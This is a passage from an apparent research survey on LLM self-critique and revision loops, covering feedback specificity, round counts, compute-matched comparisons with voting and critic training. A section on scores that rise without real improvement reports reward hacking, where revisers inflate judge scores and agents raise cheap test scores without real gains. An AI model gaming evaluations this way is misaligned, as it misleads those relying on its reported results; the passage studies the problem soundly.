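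*Self-Refine* includes one of the first comparisons of different kinds of critique. Madaan and colleagues wanted feedback to be "specific", identifying the phrases to change, and "actionable", containing a concrete action that would probably improve the answer. These qualities correspond roughly to locating the error and suggesting the repair. The researchers compared such feedback with generic comments, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and with no feedback.

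| Task | Specific and actionable | Generic | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Generic comments produced 44% to 72% of the benefit. The rest came from making the feedback specific and actionable, but the experiment changed both at once, so we can't tell which mattered.

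Feedback on mathematics problems lacked a reliable judgment of whether the answer was right. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and self-criticism raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The gains grew to more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. Part of that increase may have come from not changing answers that were already right.

In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) make the clearest attempt to separate explanation from suggestion. They trained models to write a score, a reason for the score, a suggestion and then a revised answer, all under a single grading criterion. A suggestion might be to insert a step that rules out negative values. They then trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model without some of these parts.

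| Version | Share of answers improved |
|---|---|
| Score, reason, suggestion and revision | 73.5% |
| Without the reason | 60.5% |
| Without the suggestion | 61.6% |
| Revision only | 62.4% |

Neither the reason nor the suggestion helped on its own, but together they added 11 points. This may be because a suggestion is easy to misapply without a reason, and a small model has trouble working out what to change from the reason alone.

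Another possible explanation is that removing a part also removes reasoning the model would have done before revising, since the same model writes every part in one output. An older 7-billion-parameter model without this training improved 69.5% of answers, more than any of the reduced versions, so training a model to skip the analysis may have made it worse at revising. GPT-5 wrote the training examples and also judged the improvements, which could favour the full version. The experiment is good evidence for writing out both parts before a revision, but weaker evidence about what a separate critic should send to a reviser.

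Du and colleagues also compared the reasons and suggestions of seven untrained open models with GPT-5's. All seven matched GPT-5 more closely on reasons than on suggestions. This may mean that proposing a repair is harder than explaining a fault, though it could also be because one fault often has several good repairs.

Other experiments remove whole stages from a repair system. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) tests a system that corrects optimisation problems formulated by language models. Removing its diagnosis stage lowered final accuracy by 14.7 points, while removing its method of controlled local repair lowered it by 7.1. But without the diagnosis stage the system also detected fewer errors, so the 14.7-point drop combines the effect of missing more errors with the effect of not explaining them. The overall result also understates the value of controlled local repair, because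 other parts of the system partly made up for failed local repairs. When the researchers held the detected errors fixed and looked only at cases sent for local repair, the controlled method's success rate was 20 points higher than a generic method's, compared with 12.5 points higher in the full system.

*RefactorAssist* (2026), a system for restructuring code, got its best results when the reviser received the code changes, the error log and a model's explanation together. The explanation included a hint about the fix, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of finding the error from the effect of suggesting the repair either.

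### Why sound advice can fail

A correct diagnosis doesn't help a model that lacks the skill to fix the error. In the coat problem, a model might accept the correction that the discount applies to the original price but still be unable to calculate that price from £80. The base-16 multiplication in *Feedback Friction* was probably another example.

Software repair systems can also locate a bug correctly and still fail to fix it. *RGFL* (2026) examined 209 real bugs that its repair system had failed to fix. In 21 of them, the system had found the right file, part of the file and line, but its patch still failed. When the researchers supplied the correct part of the file in cases where the system had chosen the wrong one, 70 of those bugs remained unfixed. Location was still a large problem, since the system had the wrong line in 175 of the 209 cases.

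Kim and colleagues gave identical critiques to revisers of different sizes. The larger revisers followed the critiques more closely and improved their answers more. Replacing a small critic with a larger one didn't reliably increase how closely revisers followed the critiques or how much their answers improved.

However, the ability to follow advice can also lead an agent to fail. In *Opera* (2026), a critic sent notes to coding agents during long tasks. With the notes, stronger agents completed more tasks they would otherwise have failed, but they also failed more tasks they would otherwise have completed. Weaker agents gained less and seldom did worse.

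### Why specific advice can backfire

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared specific and vague feedback. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, each had one chance to repair 572 faulty programs. The vague feedback was a standard message that the code was wrong and needed fixing. For the specific feedback, GPT-4o-mini wrote suggestions, with or without access to a correct program.

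| Feedback | All programs | HumanEval (short exercises) | SWE-bench Verified (real projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The code is wrong" | 53.1% | 79.6% | 43.5% |
| Suggestions, without the solution | 48.8% | 72.1% | 43.4% |
| Suggestions, with the solution | 62.9% | 89.0% | 58.4% |
| Static analysis of the code | 49.2% | 81.4% | 34.9% |
| Test results | 57.9% | 85.9% | 47.6% |

Revisers scored 10 points higher with suggestions from a critic that had the solution than with the vague message. When the same critic didn't have the solution, its suggestions lowered scores by 4 points relative to the vague message, and all five revisers did worse. In one case, a program passed too many arguments to a function. The critic without the solution wrote detailed advice about encryption keys and hashing, and the reviser added elaborate error handling but left the extra argument in place.

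Feedback from static analysis can backfire even when it is accurate. It reports things like unused variables and poor style, which may be real faults but not the one that makes the program fail. On real projects, this feedback did almost 9 points worse than the vague message.

A little algebra shows when a suggestion is worth making. Let $v$ be the share of answers that the reviser repairs after a vague comment, $s$ the share after a sound suggestion, and $w$ the share after a wrong one. If a fraction $p$ of suggestions are sound, they beat vague comments when $ps+(1-p)w>v$, or

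$$p > \frac{v-w}{s-w}.$$

Dai and colleagues don't report $w$. If it is 35%, then with $v=53\%$ and $s=63\%$, at least 64% of suggestions must be sound. On the short exercises, where $v$ is 80% and $s$ is 89%, the threshold rises to 83%. Bad advice does more harm to a reviser that can find most errors by itself, which may be why the unaided suggestions hurt most on the easiest programs.

One possible safeguard is to test each revision and discard the bad ones, though this can't supply the good revisions that a better diagnosis might have produced. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) tried this safeguard on formal specifications, which are precise descriptions of problems for a solver. In one planning domain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke 17 specifications and fixed one when it used its own diagnosis as feedback. The researchers then applied the same acceptance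 test to revisions guided by self-diagnosis and to those guided by a deterministic checker. Self-diagnosis still did worse in 16 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.8 to 20.7 points.

### How much detail to include

In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critique's presentation matters when its main message stays the same. Seven open models translated parliamentary sentences from English or German into other languages. Each model also scored all the translations out of 100, and the original translator revised its work using the score and any accompanying comments. The researchers measured the results with xCOMET, an automatic metric, multiplied by 100.

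On average, one round of revision lowered quality from 83.46 to 82.13. Quality was lowest with self-feedback, at 81.40. The table shows the four translators with the lowest and highest original scores. Its last column uses the other model that proved to be the best critic for each language direction, a choice that a user couldn't make in advance.

| Translator | Original | Self-feedback | Best other critic |
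|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 79.26 | 75.16 | 80.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.66 | 81.89 | 83.70 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.55 | 83.39 | 83.61 |
| Gemma3-27B | 85.60 | 83.47 | 84.06 |

Even with the best critic, the strong translators got worse because they changed parts that were already good. The mathematical model predicts the same decline for a generator that starts above its loop's ceiling. Results also varied by language pair. Revision raised quality by 3.29 points for German-to-Chinese translation, where the original translations were poor, but lowered it by 5.01 points for English-to-Spanish.

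These critics had an unusually minimal prompt that asked only for a score, so any explanation they gave was incidental. Critics told to find errors and propose changes might have done better. Still, a second pass with no feedback raised quality by 0.39 points on a sample of 2,700 translations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.70), which suggests that the feedback, rather than the act of revising, caused the damage.

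The researchers next had GPT-OSS-20B rewrite 29,400 of the comments in different styles and told it to preserve the score, the main issue and the recommendation. In one German example, the short version named two inaccurate phrases and recommended revising them. The detailed version also explained what the translation got right and how each phrase changed the meaning.

Average quality was 83.30 with short comments and 80.67 with detailed ones. Short comments led to better results for every combination of translator and language direction, and results were also better with them on a second automatic metric. Length doesn't seem to be the main cause, since it made almost no difference within either group. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra detail may draw the reviser's attention to too many places, or that short comments may resemble the instructions that models learn to follow in training.

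The effects of form are less certain. Scores were 83.69 with structured comments, 83.43 with free text and 83.50 with a neutral tone, all higher than with the original comments. Positive and negative tones led to slightly lower scores, 81.78 and 81.69. But structured comments had no advantage over the originals on the second metric, and the negative rewrites sometimes made the criticism more severe.

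When a model reworded comments but kept them nearly identical, quality fell by 1.87 points compared with the originals, so the low score for detailed comments could come partly from the rewording. The comparison between short and detailed comments is more reliable because the same model rewrote both. Critics that wrote short comments from the start also did 1.15 points better than critics that wrote detailed ones.

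On a smaller set of translations, a second round of critique lowered quality from 81.95 to 78.79 with the original comments, which critics wrote without special instructions, and from 79.4 to 78.5 with short comments. Short comments worked better than detailed ones, but not reliably better than the original ones.

Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that supporting detail can hurt. It doesn't show whether the main issue or the recommendation is worth keeping, because they never tested the two separately.

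### Whether a sound direction is enough

Jin and colleagues used weak critics to improve a stronger model's answers, and they argue that a critic only needs to point in a direction that isn't misleading. For the coat problem, "Check what the 20% refers to" would probably be enough for a capable model. The success of generic comments in *Self-Refine* supports this view. So does the human feedback that Olausson and colleagues collected, because its main advantage over GPT-4's feedback was accuracy.

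Jin and colleagues add that a good critique of one answer can also help with other answers to the same question. Locating an error in one answer can't explain this benefit, since the other answers may not contain that error. The critique might instead point out a missing condition or suggest a better method. But some of these critiques may have worked by giving the answer away.

The view has two weaknesses. First, "not misleading" is a harder standard to meet than it sounds, because even a true comment about an irrelevant fault can misdirect the reviser. Second, pointing the reviser in the right direction helps only if it can do the remaining work and wouldn't have done it unprompted. In the *RGFL* cases, the reviser couldn't produce a working patch even at the right location. In translation, the models improved slightly without any feedback, so a critic was useful only if its feedback led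 to a larger improvement, and most critics' feedback did not.

A critic that is confident it has found an error but unsure how to fix it should usually just describe the error, at least when the model doing the revision is strong. A weak model may also need a suggested repair, but it is less likely to notice when the suggestion is wrong.

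## How many rounds help, and how much of the gain is only extra computation

A critique loop can raise accuracy even if its critiques contribute nothing. Each round also lets the model reread its answer and write more text, and either can help by itself.

### Two controls

A no-critique baseline, where the reviser is told only to improve the answer, measures the benefit of looking at the answer again. In *fresh sampling*, the model answers the question several times from scratch, using as many tokens or answers as the critique loop, and the most common answer becomes the final one. This measures the benefit of generating more text.

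Imagine a model that faces 100 problems. On 60 of them it gives the right answer 80% of the time, and on the other 40 it never does, so it gets 48 right on average. After one round of critique, it gets 54 right. The critique seems to have gained six problems. But if the model also gets 54 right when someone simply tells it to check its answer, the gain came from the second look. The loop also wrote three texts: an answer, a critique and a revision. If the model writes three separate answers instead, the chance that at least two are right on one of the 60 problems is

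$$0.8^3 + 3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2 = 0.896,$$

which again comes to 54 problems.

A critique that beats the no-critique baseline contains something useful, but it may still be a poor use of tokens. In an experiment by Olausson and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 did about as well repairing its own programs as it did writing the same number of new ones.

If the reviser is stronger than the generator, the reviser's accuracy when working alone also matters. In *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026), Gemini Flash reviewed GPT-4o-mini's answers to graduate-level science questions, and accuracy rose from 33.3% to 87.4%. But Gemini Flash scored 89.9% when it answered the questions without seeing GPT-4o-mini's attempts, so reviewing them added nothing.

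### Early tests of self-correction

In *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022), a model revised harmful replies up to four times. The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, while the benefit of later ones was less obvious to a reader. The paper also tested asking for a revision without a critique. Critiques made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. Even the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The instruction to revise already told the model to remove harmful content, so a capable model probably didn't need a critique to know what to change.

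A year later, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some well-known gains from self-correction depended on the answer key, which earlier researchers had used to stop the loop once the answer was right. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds with and without the key.

| Model and task | First answer | Stopping with the answer key | Without the key |
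|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Using the answer key hid the cases where revision would have changed a correct answer to a wrong one. On common-sense questions, the wrong options often look relevant, and asking GPT-3.5 to find problems may have led it to choose one of them.

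Huang and colleagues found two other unfair comparisons. A debate among three copies of ChatGPT reached 83.0% on grade-school mathematics after producing nine answers, but a vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. In a writing task from *Self-Refine*, the model had to use 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt clearly asked for all of them. *Self-Refine* reported that revision raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues asked for every concept at the start, the first answers covered 81.8%, and self-correction lowered coverage to 75.1%.

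Newer models make fewer answers worse when they revise, but they don't reliably improve either. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% on multiple-choice mathematics after revising its own answers, and GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. The study also tested whether revising works better than answering again without seeing the first answer. On the mathematics questions, none of five older models did significantly better by revising. On questions about the order of events, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, by 1.8 points. With up to five passes, the gain was close to zero after the first. The models revised without a separate written critique, so these results are more about the effect of reconsidering an answer than the effect of critique.

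### *Refining Over Resampling*

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains. It tests four small open models on five sets of mathematics problems. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem and put each solution through four rounds. In every round, it continued or rewrote the solution, criticised the result and corrected it. The final answer was the most common of the eight corrected answers. The paper also tests the two Qwen models without the critique. The table gives average accuracy over the five sets.

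| Model | Vote over eight plain answers | Revised without critique | Revised with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2 | 21.9 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0 | 42.7 | 44.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0 | not tested | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | not tested | 24.9 |

Critiques account for about a third of the Qwen models' gains. That share is uncertain because three of the five test sets are so small that one problem changes the score by 2.5 or 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the smaller Qwen model rose from 29.4% to 55.6% without critiques and to 58.0% with them, so critiques contributed only 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained.

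Bilal and colleagues varied the number of rounds on a set of 40 competition problems.

| Model | No revision | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 27.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 27.5 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 40.0 |

Ministral did best with two rounds and Qwen with four. Both models did worse with five rounds than with four. A ten-point difference is only four problems, so how the later rounds rank means little.

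Over the rounds, revision kept correcting some wrong majority answers and made few right ones wrong. Among individual solutions, however, revision spoiled more answers than it fixed for some models and rounds. Voting reduced the effect of these errors, since they change the majority answer only if enough of the eight solutions go wrong together.

In the paper's worked example, the critique may have had little to do with the result. The solution already had the right answer for the angle $x$, 28°, before its reasoning was criticized in the second round. The critique included the equation $124+x+90=180$, which would make the angle negative. The model did not use the equation, rebuilt the argument and arrived at 28° again. Bilal and colleagues present this as a success for the critique, but the critique looks more like a prompt to start over. In another of the eight solutions, the answer was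 right after the second and third rounds, and the critique missed the error that made it wrong in the fourth.

The loop also used far more computation than voting. Each solution took 13 texts instead of one. If eight plain answers take eight times as much computation as one, then by the paper's figures the loop used between 6 and 34 times as much as voting, depending on the model. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the methods with equal computation. They report how much accuracy rose per unit of extra computation, but that doesn't show how much voting's accuracy would have risen with the same amount.

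### Comparisons at equal computation

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, made the missing comparison between *Self-Refine* and voting. He gave Qwen2.5 models three rounds of self-critique on 150 questions each from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MATH-500, then measured how well voting did with the same total number of tokens.

| Model and test | Single answer | Three rounds of self-critique | Vote with the same tokens |
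|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

In five of the six cases, three rounds of self-critique gave the same accuracy as a single answer. Voting scored 3.6 to 6.3 points higher than self-critique. Each difference is uncertain with only 150 questions, but voting was ahead in all six cases. The comparison also favours self-critique, because it doesn't count the computation used to reread earlier answers.

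The 58% from *Refining Over Resampling* is close to what Mirzaei reached without any revision. Voting over 16 answers from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave 55.8% on MATH-500. The comparison is loose because the two model versions differ, but some of the gain from revision may have come from the untuned model starting to give answers it could already work out.

A larger model had the same problem. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 exam questions. Self-refinement scored below a single answer (64.3%), while voting reached 68.7%. Having the model write several separate answers and then combine them reached 71.4% with a comparable amount of computation. So reading earlier answers can help, at least when there are several independent ones. In debates, adding participants helped more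 reliably than adding rounds.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025), which compared separate attempts with attempts that built on earlier ones, using five open models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi families. With equal token limits, building on earlier attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. For the largest Qwen3 model, six successive attempts reached 76.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 30.0% for a vote over six separate ones.

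But each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens, which is short for a competition problem. A model that runs out of tokens can continue in its next attempt if it sees its earlier work, whereas a separate attempt has to start again. This could explain why the largest gaps were on AIME. On the science questions, most of the gaps for GPT-OSS and Kimi were below four points. The successive attempts also had no separate critique step, so the experiment is better evidence that continuing unfinished work helps than that critique does.

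Choosing when to refine may also change how refinement compares with voting. *CoRefine* (2026) uses a model's confidence to decide when to stop. On one AIME test, it scored 90.0% with about a fifth of the tokens used by a vote over 20 answers, which scored 90.6%. On a harder competition, it beat the vote by 11.7 points with nearly the same amount of computation.

### How many rounds

Most recent curves rise quickly and then flatten, as in *Feedback Friction*, but the number of useful rounds varies.

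| System | Start | After round 1 | Highest score | Round 1's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TableSeek*, GLM-Z1 | 6.2 | 20.6 | 22.5 (round 8) | 88% |
| *TableSeek*, Qwen3.5-9B | 30.6 | 34.9 | 36.8 (round 5) | 69% |
| *TableSeek*, Qwen3-30B | 20.1 | 30.1 | 39.2 (round 7) | 52% |
| *Write, Execute, Refine* | 67.3 | 70.7 | 76.6 (round 2) | 36% |
| *ProCrit* | 81.1 | 83.1 | 83.3 (after round 1) | 91% |

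In *TableSeek* (2026), agents search collections of tables for evidence. Of three models given the same task, one made almost all of its gains in the first round, while another kept improving until the seventh. *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026) revises written instructions for AI agents based on how the agents performed. A third revision lowered the score to 75.3, a loss of about two tasks out of 150. *ProCrit* (2026) detects sarcasm in posts with images and uses the same critic in every round. Its score stayed between 82.8 and 83.3 from the second round to the fifth.

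Systems without a critic produce the same curve as *ProCrit*, so the curve doesn't show that *ProCrit*'s critic had run out of useful feedback. *From States to States* (2026) has a model re-evaluate its own reasoning about images and text, and *InftyThink+* (2026) has a model summarise its work and continue from the summary. Both found large early gains and then little change.

### How measurement creates or hides a plateau

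The scoring method can change a loop's curve as much as a better critic would. The example loop from the mathematical model, which starts at 40% accuracy with a fix rate of 30% and a keep rate of 90%, gives three different curves depending on the scoring method.

| Scoring method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the latest answer | 54% | 62% | 67% | 72% |
| Stop when the critic approves | 54% | 58% | 60% | 61% |
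| Count a problem if any answer so far was right | 58% | 71% | 79% | 90% |

The second curve flattens early because the critic has approved some wrong answers. Counting a problem as solved if any round got it right hides the cases where a later round made a correct answer wrong. It gives exactly the same numbers as using an answer key to stop at the first correct answer.

*Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) uses this kind of cumulative count. Success rose from about 62% on the first attempt to 70% by the second, 75% by the third and 79% by the fifth. Later attempts also solved a smaller share of the remaining tasks. The second solved 21% of them and the third 17%, but the fourth and fifth solved only about 8% each. After the third attempt, the agents mostly reused earlier sequences of tools with small changes.

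A stop rule can also prevent the loop from running at all. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method in which the model judges its answer and tries again only if it finds it wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter model approved its first answer to every question. Reflexion looked like one of the better methods only because it produced a single answer and so took little computation. When Mirzaei forced the model to reflect and retry three times, it scored 5 and 9 points below voting on the two tests. Accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed that the model never revised, so studies of such loops should also report how often the model revises its answers.

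### Scores that rise without real improvement

Essays and plans have no answer key, so researchers often use a model to score them. Revision can then raise the score without improving the work, a problem known as *reward hacking*. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed this with 23 college application essays. A model revised each essay five times using comments and scores from a second copy of itself, and three people graded every version by the same rubric.

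When GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged the essays, the scores it gave rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving in both sets of ratings. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but by less, and the human ratings of its later essays rose.

The history of the exchange seems to matter more than the judge's general ability. Another copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. The experiment used only 23 essays and two old models, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

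Later studies also found that repeated revision can fail to improve the result. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model kept refining its answers with no judge to reject bad revisions. The answers grew wordier, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. *SpecBench* (2026) includes a study of agents that repeatedly optimised code against a test that took little compute. In 73.8% of the GPU code optimisations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimisations, the test score improved but performance on the real task didn't. Running the code therefore doesn't ensure real improvement if the test measures the wrong thing.

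### When to stop, change the critic or start again

A developer with some labelled problems can score the latest answers after each round and stop when revision no longer corrects more answers than it makes wrong. For questions with short, checkable answers, another round is worthwhile only if it also improves results more than using the same number of tokens to generate new answers. The evidence suggests starting with one to three rounds. More rounds may help when each one brings new information, such as search results, or lets the model finish work it had to cut short.

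If the critic's scores keep rising, the developer can check them by showing the latest version to a judge that hasn't seen the earlier ones. If the two disagree, the developer should change how the critic works, and rewording its instructions may not be enough. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), four rounds of refining a judge's instructions didn't improve it, but making it write its reasons before its score did. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge approved 71.9% of wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. A stronger critic can also help, though in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* showing a model a stronger model's answers helped only in the first round.

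Starting again makes more sense when the reviser keeps returning to the same wrong answer, or when the draft is weak and the reviser is strong. On programming problems, Ning and colleagues gave strong revisers either a weaker model's program or an empty template. The revisers solved more problems with the template, and for one pair of models the weak program did more harm on harder problems. The revisers also did better with the template than with no draft, by 26 and 43 points, perhaps because it helped them produce complete programs in the right format. With the roles reversed, strong drafts helped weak revisers, so a weak reviser should usually keep a strong draft.

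If a model starts an essay again several times, no two drafts will match, so there is no most common answer to pick. Mirzaei suggests that self-criticism may well beat picking one draft arbitrarily, which is the realistic alternative.

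## Experiments that train a better critic

Swapping in a stronger critic doesn't test criticism alone, because a stronger critic is usually also better at solving the problems. Training experiments test more directly whether the critic limits the gains from repeated critique. Researchers train one model to write better critiques and leave the generator and reviser unchanged, so any improvement in the revised answers must come from the new critiques.

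*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes a critic with 4 billion parameters that learned from the successes and failures of an unchanged model. The critic raised that model's success rate on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each combine several facts, by 25 percentage points, and it also helped larger models that were not used in its training. But on tasks that a model can solve in one pass, the same training can produce a critic that improves results without getting better at criticism, because it writes out a full solution for the other model to copy.

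### Learning from test results

Xie and colleagues, whose CodeContests figures appeared in the mathematical model, call their training method CTRL. It has an imitation stage and a reinforcement stage.

For the imitation stage, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote programs for 18,820 programming problems, and the researchers ran the programs on tests. They turned each result into a hint for the critic:

- If the program passed every test, the hint recommended short, positive feedback.
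- If it failed every test, the hint recommended asking for a fresh start.
- If it passed only some, the hint gave a failed test's input, the expected output and the actual output.
- If it crashed, the hint gave the faulty code and the error.

The critic could see the hint when it wrote a critique, but was told not to mention it. The researchers then trained the critic to produce the same critiques from the problem and the program alone.

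There was good reason to expect useful critiques from a model that could see test results. When Qwen2.5-Coder had test results but no training as a critic, its critiques raised accuracy on CodeContests from 7.88% to 11.76% and made no correct answers wrong. Without test results, its critiques raised accuracy only to 8.36%. Giving the reviser the raw test results without a critique raised it to 8.97%, so explaining the failures helped more than showing the results alone.

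In the reinforcement stage, the critic writes eight critiques of the same program, and the reviser writes one new program for each. A critique earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 if the new program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Training compares each reward with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If two of the eight critiques lead to working programs, those two score about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Training makes critiques like the first two more likely and critiques like the others less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that program, so training concentrates on cases where the critique makes a difference.

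Training the critic by imitation alone raised the average F1 score of its verdicts from 61 to 69. F1 penalises both missed cases and false positives. Accuracy after revision didn't change, because the loop fixed more programs but also broke more, as the earlier counts showed.

The F1 scores make it possible to work out roughly what happened, in terms of the four numbers $d$, $r$, $f$ and $h$ from the mathematical model. The calculation assumes that the verdicts and revisions concern the same programs and that the reviser changes only rejected ones. (It also assumes that the paper's column headings for passed and failed programs are swapped, since the scores would otherwise be impossible.)

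| Critic | Wrong programs rejected ($d$) | Repaired after rejection ($r$) | Right programs rejected ($f$) | Spoiled after rejection ($h$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81% | 3.1% | 34% | 68% |
| After imitation | 96% | 4.0% | 63% | 61% |
| After reinforcement | 90% | 5.7% | 37% | 29% |

Imitation training seems to have taught the critic to reject almost every program, including most of the correct ones. Its verdict score still improved because more than nine in ten programs were wrong. Reinforcement learning brought false alarms back to about their original level. More importantly, it made the critiques less harmful when the verdict was wrong and more useful when it was right. The figures in the last two columns are rough because so few programs were correct to begin with.

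After both stages of training, the critic raised accuracy to 11.76% in one round, the same as the untrained critic had achieved when shown test results. The trained critic also prompted larger rewrites than self-critique did. As a side effect, the revised code was slower. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer programming problems, 16.6% of the revised programs timed out, compared with 10.5% of the first answers.

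Xie and colleagues also used the critic to advise GPT-4o, a stronger programmer than the model it had trained with.

| Critic advising GPT-4o | CodeContests, 1 round | CodeContests, 5 rounds | LiveCodeBench, 1 round | LiveCodeBench, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.24 | 19.52 | 35.36 | 35.54 |
| GPT-4o itself | 20.97 | 20.61 | 34.82 | 35.18 |
| Trained Qwen2.5-Coder | 23.03 | 25.45 | 33.39 | 34.11 |

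GPT-4o's first answers scored 20.61% on CodeContests and 32.32% on LiveCodeBench. Only the trained critic improved the CodeContests score substantially, and the gain grew over five rounds. On LiveCodeBench, it helped less than the other two critics. A weaker model can therefore learn to advise a stronger one, but the benefit of training didn't carry over to every set of problems.

### Why rewarding only the revision leaves verdicts weak

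CTRL's reinforcement stage rewards a critique only for what the reviser does with it, so the critic has a weak incentive to judge answers correctly. The critic still gets the full reward when it calls a correct answer wrong and the reviser ignores the critique, and it gets no reward when it correctly rejects a wrong answer that the reviser can't fix.

The four numbers show how this distorts verdicts. Suppose that, as far as the critic can tell, an answer has a chance $q$ of being right. An objection spoils a right answer with probability $qh$ and repairs a wrong one with probability $(1-q)r$. A critic that earns 1 for every right revision should object only if

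$$(1-q)\,r > q\,h.$$

With $r=10\%$ and $h=20\%$, the critic does best to object only when $q$ is below one third, which means calling an answer "correct" even when it is 60% likely to be wrong.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) saw this kind of caution in *Critique-RL*. They trained critics based on Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school mathematics and tried three rewards. Two of these rewarded the critic for a right revision or for an improvement over the first answer. Critics trained with either one spoiled fewer right answers but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. The two rewards create the same incentive because the critic can't change the first answer.

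The third reward was 1 for fixing a wrong answer but only 0.2 for preserving a right one. In the example, the critic then gains by objecting whenever $q$ is below 71%, so it should reject many answers that it considers probably right. The actual critic also became too aggressive. It fixed more wrong answers but spoiled no fewer right ones. Under each of the three rewards, the critic's verdicts improved on one kind of answer, right or wrong, and got worse on the other.

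*Critique-RL* therefore starts with a stage that rewards the critic only for judging answers correctly. The second stage also rewards it when the revised answer is correct, and penalizes it for drifting away from the first-stage critic. The table compares this critic with one trained by CTRL's method, using Qwen2.5-7B in all roles.

| Test | First answer | Revised, CTRL | Revised, two stages | Verdicts correct, CTRL | Verdicts correct, two stages |
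|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7 | 53.9 | 58.4 | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| GSM8K | 75.7 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 83.4 | 90.4 |
| AQuA | 63.4 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 78.1 |

The two-stage critic's advantage comes from more than its verdicts. It still led to better revisions than the other critics when Xi and colleagues supplied true verdicts, so that the critics didn't have to judge the answers themselves. Extra computation doesn't easily explain the gain either. On MATH, one answer, critique and revision scored 58.4%, while a vote over twelve answers from a generator trained directly on the problems scored 56.8%.

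But more accurate verdicts don't always help much. On TheoremQA, a test of university-level mathematics and science, a stronger reasoning model started at 21.6%. A critic trained only by imitation raised it to 29.8%, although just 24% of its verdicts were correct, barely more than if it had approved every answer. The two-stage critic was right 51% of the time but raised accuracy to only 30.4%. Most of the improvement over 21.6% probably came from giving the model a second pass.

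*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar two-part reward a few months earlier. As with CTRL, imitation had improved verdicts but barely improved revisions. On AIME 2025, it raised the share of correct verdicts from 52% to 81%, but accuracy after revision only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critics often reached the right verdict through shallow reasoning, or located an error without giving advice that the reviser could use.

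The reward in *RefCritic* is

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda R_{\text{revision}},$$

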